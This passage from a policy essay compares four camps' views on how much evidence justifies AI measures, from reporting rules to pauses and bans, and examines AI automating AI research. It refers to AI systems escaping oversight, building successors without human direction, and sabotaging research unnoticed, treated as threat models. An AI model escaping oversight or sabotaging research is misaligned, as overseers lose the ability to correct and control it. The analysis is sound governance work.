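The reactor comparison is weakest for loss of control, the harm that most worries Tegmark. Engineers can estimate how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable figures for how often an AI system will try to escape oversight. Requiring proof of safety that nobody can provide amounts to a ban, as it does for mirror bacteria. Supporters of prohibition can accept this, since they think nobody should build a system that can't be shown to be safe.

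### Where the four positions part

One disagreement is over whether acting late would work. Ball thinks governments usually regulate best after people have gained experience with a technology. Tegmark agrees about cars and fire, and would treat most AI the same way. But he thinks one mistake with superintelligence could be too many, as with hydrogen bombs.

They also disagree about the burden of proof, which has two parts. Someone has to produce the evidence, and someone has to lose if it is inconclusive. All four camps want companies to produce more evidence, because companies have most of it. They differ on who should lose:

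- For Narayanan and Kapoor, it is the government that wants to restrict people.
- For Bommasani's group, it is whoever proposes a highly committal rule.
- For Casper and colleagues, it can be the government if the rule is substantive, but companies have to accept process rules.
- For supporters of prohibition, it is the developer.

This matters a great deal because the evidence is usually inconclusive, as it was for the biological risk from Anthropic's models.

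The third disagreement is about how much harm a mistaken rule would do. Ball put the chance of AI taking control and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01%, while Tegmark put the chance of losing control without regulation at over 90%. Ball said he would not worry much about the results if the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. He would still oppose such a law, but his larger fear was that a real regulator would also block useful models because they might eliminate jobs. A narrower rule might therefore reduce opposition even from people who think the danger is remote.

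Kapoor and Narayanan cite US restrictions on exporting encryption software as an example of a damaging mistake. The government imposed them because criminals might use the software. Courts and officials later removed the limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking. By contrast, Casper and colleagues think the main risk of a badly aimed process rule is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork.

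### From reporting to a ban

The table lists five measures, roughly in order, starting with the cheapest and easiest to reverse, and shows what evidence each camp would need to justify each one. The writers state some of these positions directly, but most of the entries on security, pauses and bans are inferences from their arguments.

| Measure | Narayanan and Kapoor | Bommasani's group | Casper and colleagues | Supporters of prohibition |
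|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and outside testing | A plausible risk | A plausible risk | Ignorance about the risk | A plausible risk |
| Security for model weights | A model worth stealing | Signs that theft would add to existing dangers | Ignorance for disclosure, test results for strict standards | A model that might be dangerous if stolen |
| Limits on release | Signs that attackers would gain more than defenders and milder measures would fail | Tests showing added risk | A careful weighing of costs and benefits | No convincing case that the harms are acceptably small |
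| Conditional pause | Strong evidence that resilience cannot contain the danger | Strong evidence of a capability named in advance | Strong evidence that outsiders can check | No convincing case for safety |
| Lasting ban | Near proof of catastrophe and no milder remedy | Very strong evidence | Very strong evidence | For superintelligence, today's lack of consensus that it would be safe |

The recommendations in the rest of this section are judgements drawn from the historical cases and the arguments above, and none of the four camps has endorsed them as a set.

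All four camps can support reporting rules and outside testing now. Narayanan and Kapoor include transparency rules, incident reports and whistleblower protection among policies that would help however AI develops. A plausible danger is enough to justify them, because legislators can repeal a reporting rule that proves useless.

A company should strengthen security for its model weights once it can no longer rule out that the model would be dangerous if stolen, because it can relax security later but cannot recover stolen weights. Justifying security against state-backed hackers takes more evidence. Karnofsky thought Anthropic could not achieve that level of security in time without something close to a pause, so the case for it has to be nearly as strong as the case for a pause.

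**Limits on release.** Because nobody can recall published weights, suggestive evidence is enough to delay publishing them for a few weeks. A developer can still cut off paid access later, so restricting it for a long time requires good evidence that the model helps attackers more than existing tools do. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that freely available models are at most months behind the best ones. A limit therefore mostly delays access, and the delay is much more useful if defenders use it to fix weaknesses. The camps disagree most about lasting limits on open models, because Kapoor and Narayanan think wide access helps defenders and prevents a few companies from gaining too much power.

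To justify a **conditional pause**, governments need evidence that continuing is dangerous and that other developers would stop. But they can write the conditions before they have this evidence. Transformer points out that passing a law after a model reaches the trigger might take another 24 months. Starting the pause should require a lack of adequate safeguards and either repeated independent measurements or a serious incident.

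**A lasting ban** needs strong evidence that the danger is real and that nothing milder would work, as well as a clear test for ending the ban. The superintelligence statement has two conditions for lifting the prohibition, but no one has defined either. Charo made the same complaint about the 2015 declaration on edited babies. Supporters also differ about what the ban would cover. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thinks that no reasonable version would substantially affect AI development in the next few years. Aguirre's limits on computing power could affect it much sooner.

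### An example: AI that automates AI research

The fear is that an AI system could become able to design and train its own successor without people directing each step. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* said that AI had not reached this point but might do so sooner than most institutions were ready for, and that people could then find it much harder to keep control.

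Ball doubts that self-improvement is dangerous in itself. He points out that people have long used iron to make better iron and computers to make better computers, and neither process ran out of control. Tegmark answers that people took part in every round of improvement and limited its speed.

If people still have to do a share *h* of the research at their old speed, the research can go at most 1/*h* times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. The limit is twice the old speed if people do half the work and ten times if they do a tenth. If they do none, this limit disappears, though a shortage of chips could still slow the research. The share of work that needs people is therefore one of the most useful things to measure.

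The table sets out the main precursors.

| Precursor | Seen by early December 2026? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes most of the code at leading AI companies | Yes | Amodei's account |
| AI completes day-long software tasks with checkable answers | Yes | METR's tests |
| AI substantially speeds up progress at a leading company | Probably | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
| AI reliably chooses good research questions and designs useful tests | No | METR's staff found none of the models' proposed tests useful |
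| Each improvement brings the next one sooner without more chips or staff | Not shown | Nobody has enough repeated measurements |
| AI builds its successor without people directing each step | No known case | Anthropic said in June that it had not happened |

The first entry comes from Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. As Anthropic's chief executive, he knows the facts, but he also gains if investors believe AI is advancing quickly. A company could have AI write nearly all its code and still depend on people to decide what to try.

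Estimates of the remaining lead time differ widely, partly because they refer to different events.

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2026 | Perhaps one to two years until AI builds the next generation on its own |
| *METR Time Horizons*, early 2026 | A median of three years until AI with general human-level ability |
| AI Futures Project | Two to ten years until AI enters a loop of self-improvement |
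| METR pilot study | Under a decade until AI may match human researchers on months-long projects |

If Amodei's estimate in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Lockwood quotes, is right, between about one month and a little over a year remains. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post, extends a trend that its author expects to slow in 2026 or 2027. The pilot study, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, notes that some economic models predict years of progress in a few months once AI does the research. Ball also expects AI to accelerate AI research by about 2030, but he doesn't expect the dangers that Tegmark fears.

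These estimates differ too much to average, but they can be compared with the time a government needs to act. If a law takes 24 months, one that legislators begin now will take effect in late 2028. That is after Amodei's whole range and a few months before the median on LessWrong. The longer estimates would leave years to spare. Since nobody can rule out the shorter ones, governments should begin with the measures that take longest to prepare.

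The next table applies today's evidence to this case. The entries for the four camps are again mostly inferences.

| Measure | Narayanan and Kapoor | Bommasani's group | Casper and colleagues | Supporters of prohibition | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports and outside tests of research speed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not enough | Yes |
| Stronger security for weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not enough | Yes |
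| Limits on public release | No | Only for other dangers | Only for other dangers | Yes | Little use here |
| Writing the conditions for a pause | Doubtful | Yes | Probably | Yes, but pause now | Yes |
| Starting the pause | No | No | No | Yes | Not yet |
| Lasting ban | No | No | No | Yes, on superintelligence | No |

Limits on public release do little because a company can use a model for its own research without selling it. Rules would have to cover internal use, for instance by requiring an outside review before a company lets a new model run research with little supervision. The reviewers would need to see the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's public assessment.

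A pause would also need a way to check compliance. In its June report, Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries agreed to stop on the same terms. It mentioned treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model but gave few details, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine he did not think the call was genuine. Governments can develop ways to check compliance without relying on any company's sincerity.

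The clearest reason to start a pause would be two or three independent measurements in a row showing that progress was still accelerating, after allowing for extra chips and staff, while people did a shrinking share of the work. A second reason would be evidence that staff could no longer review the research well enough to notice sabotage. If the pace levelled off, the pause would never begin, and companies would have lost little more than what they spent on the reviews and better security.
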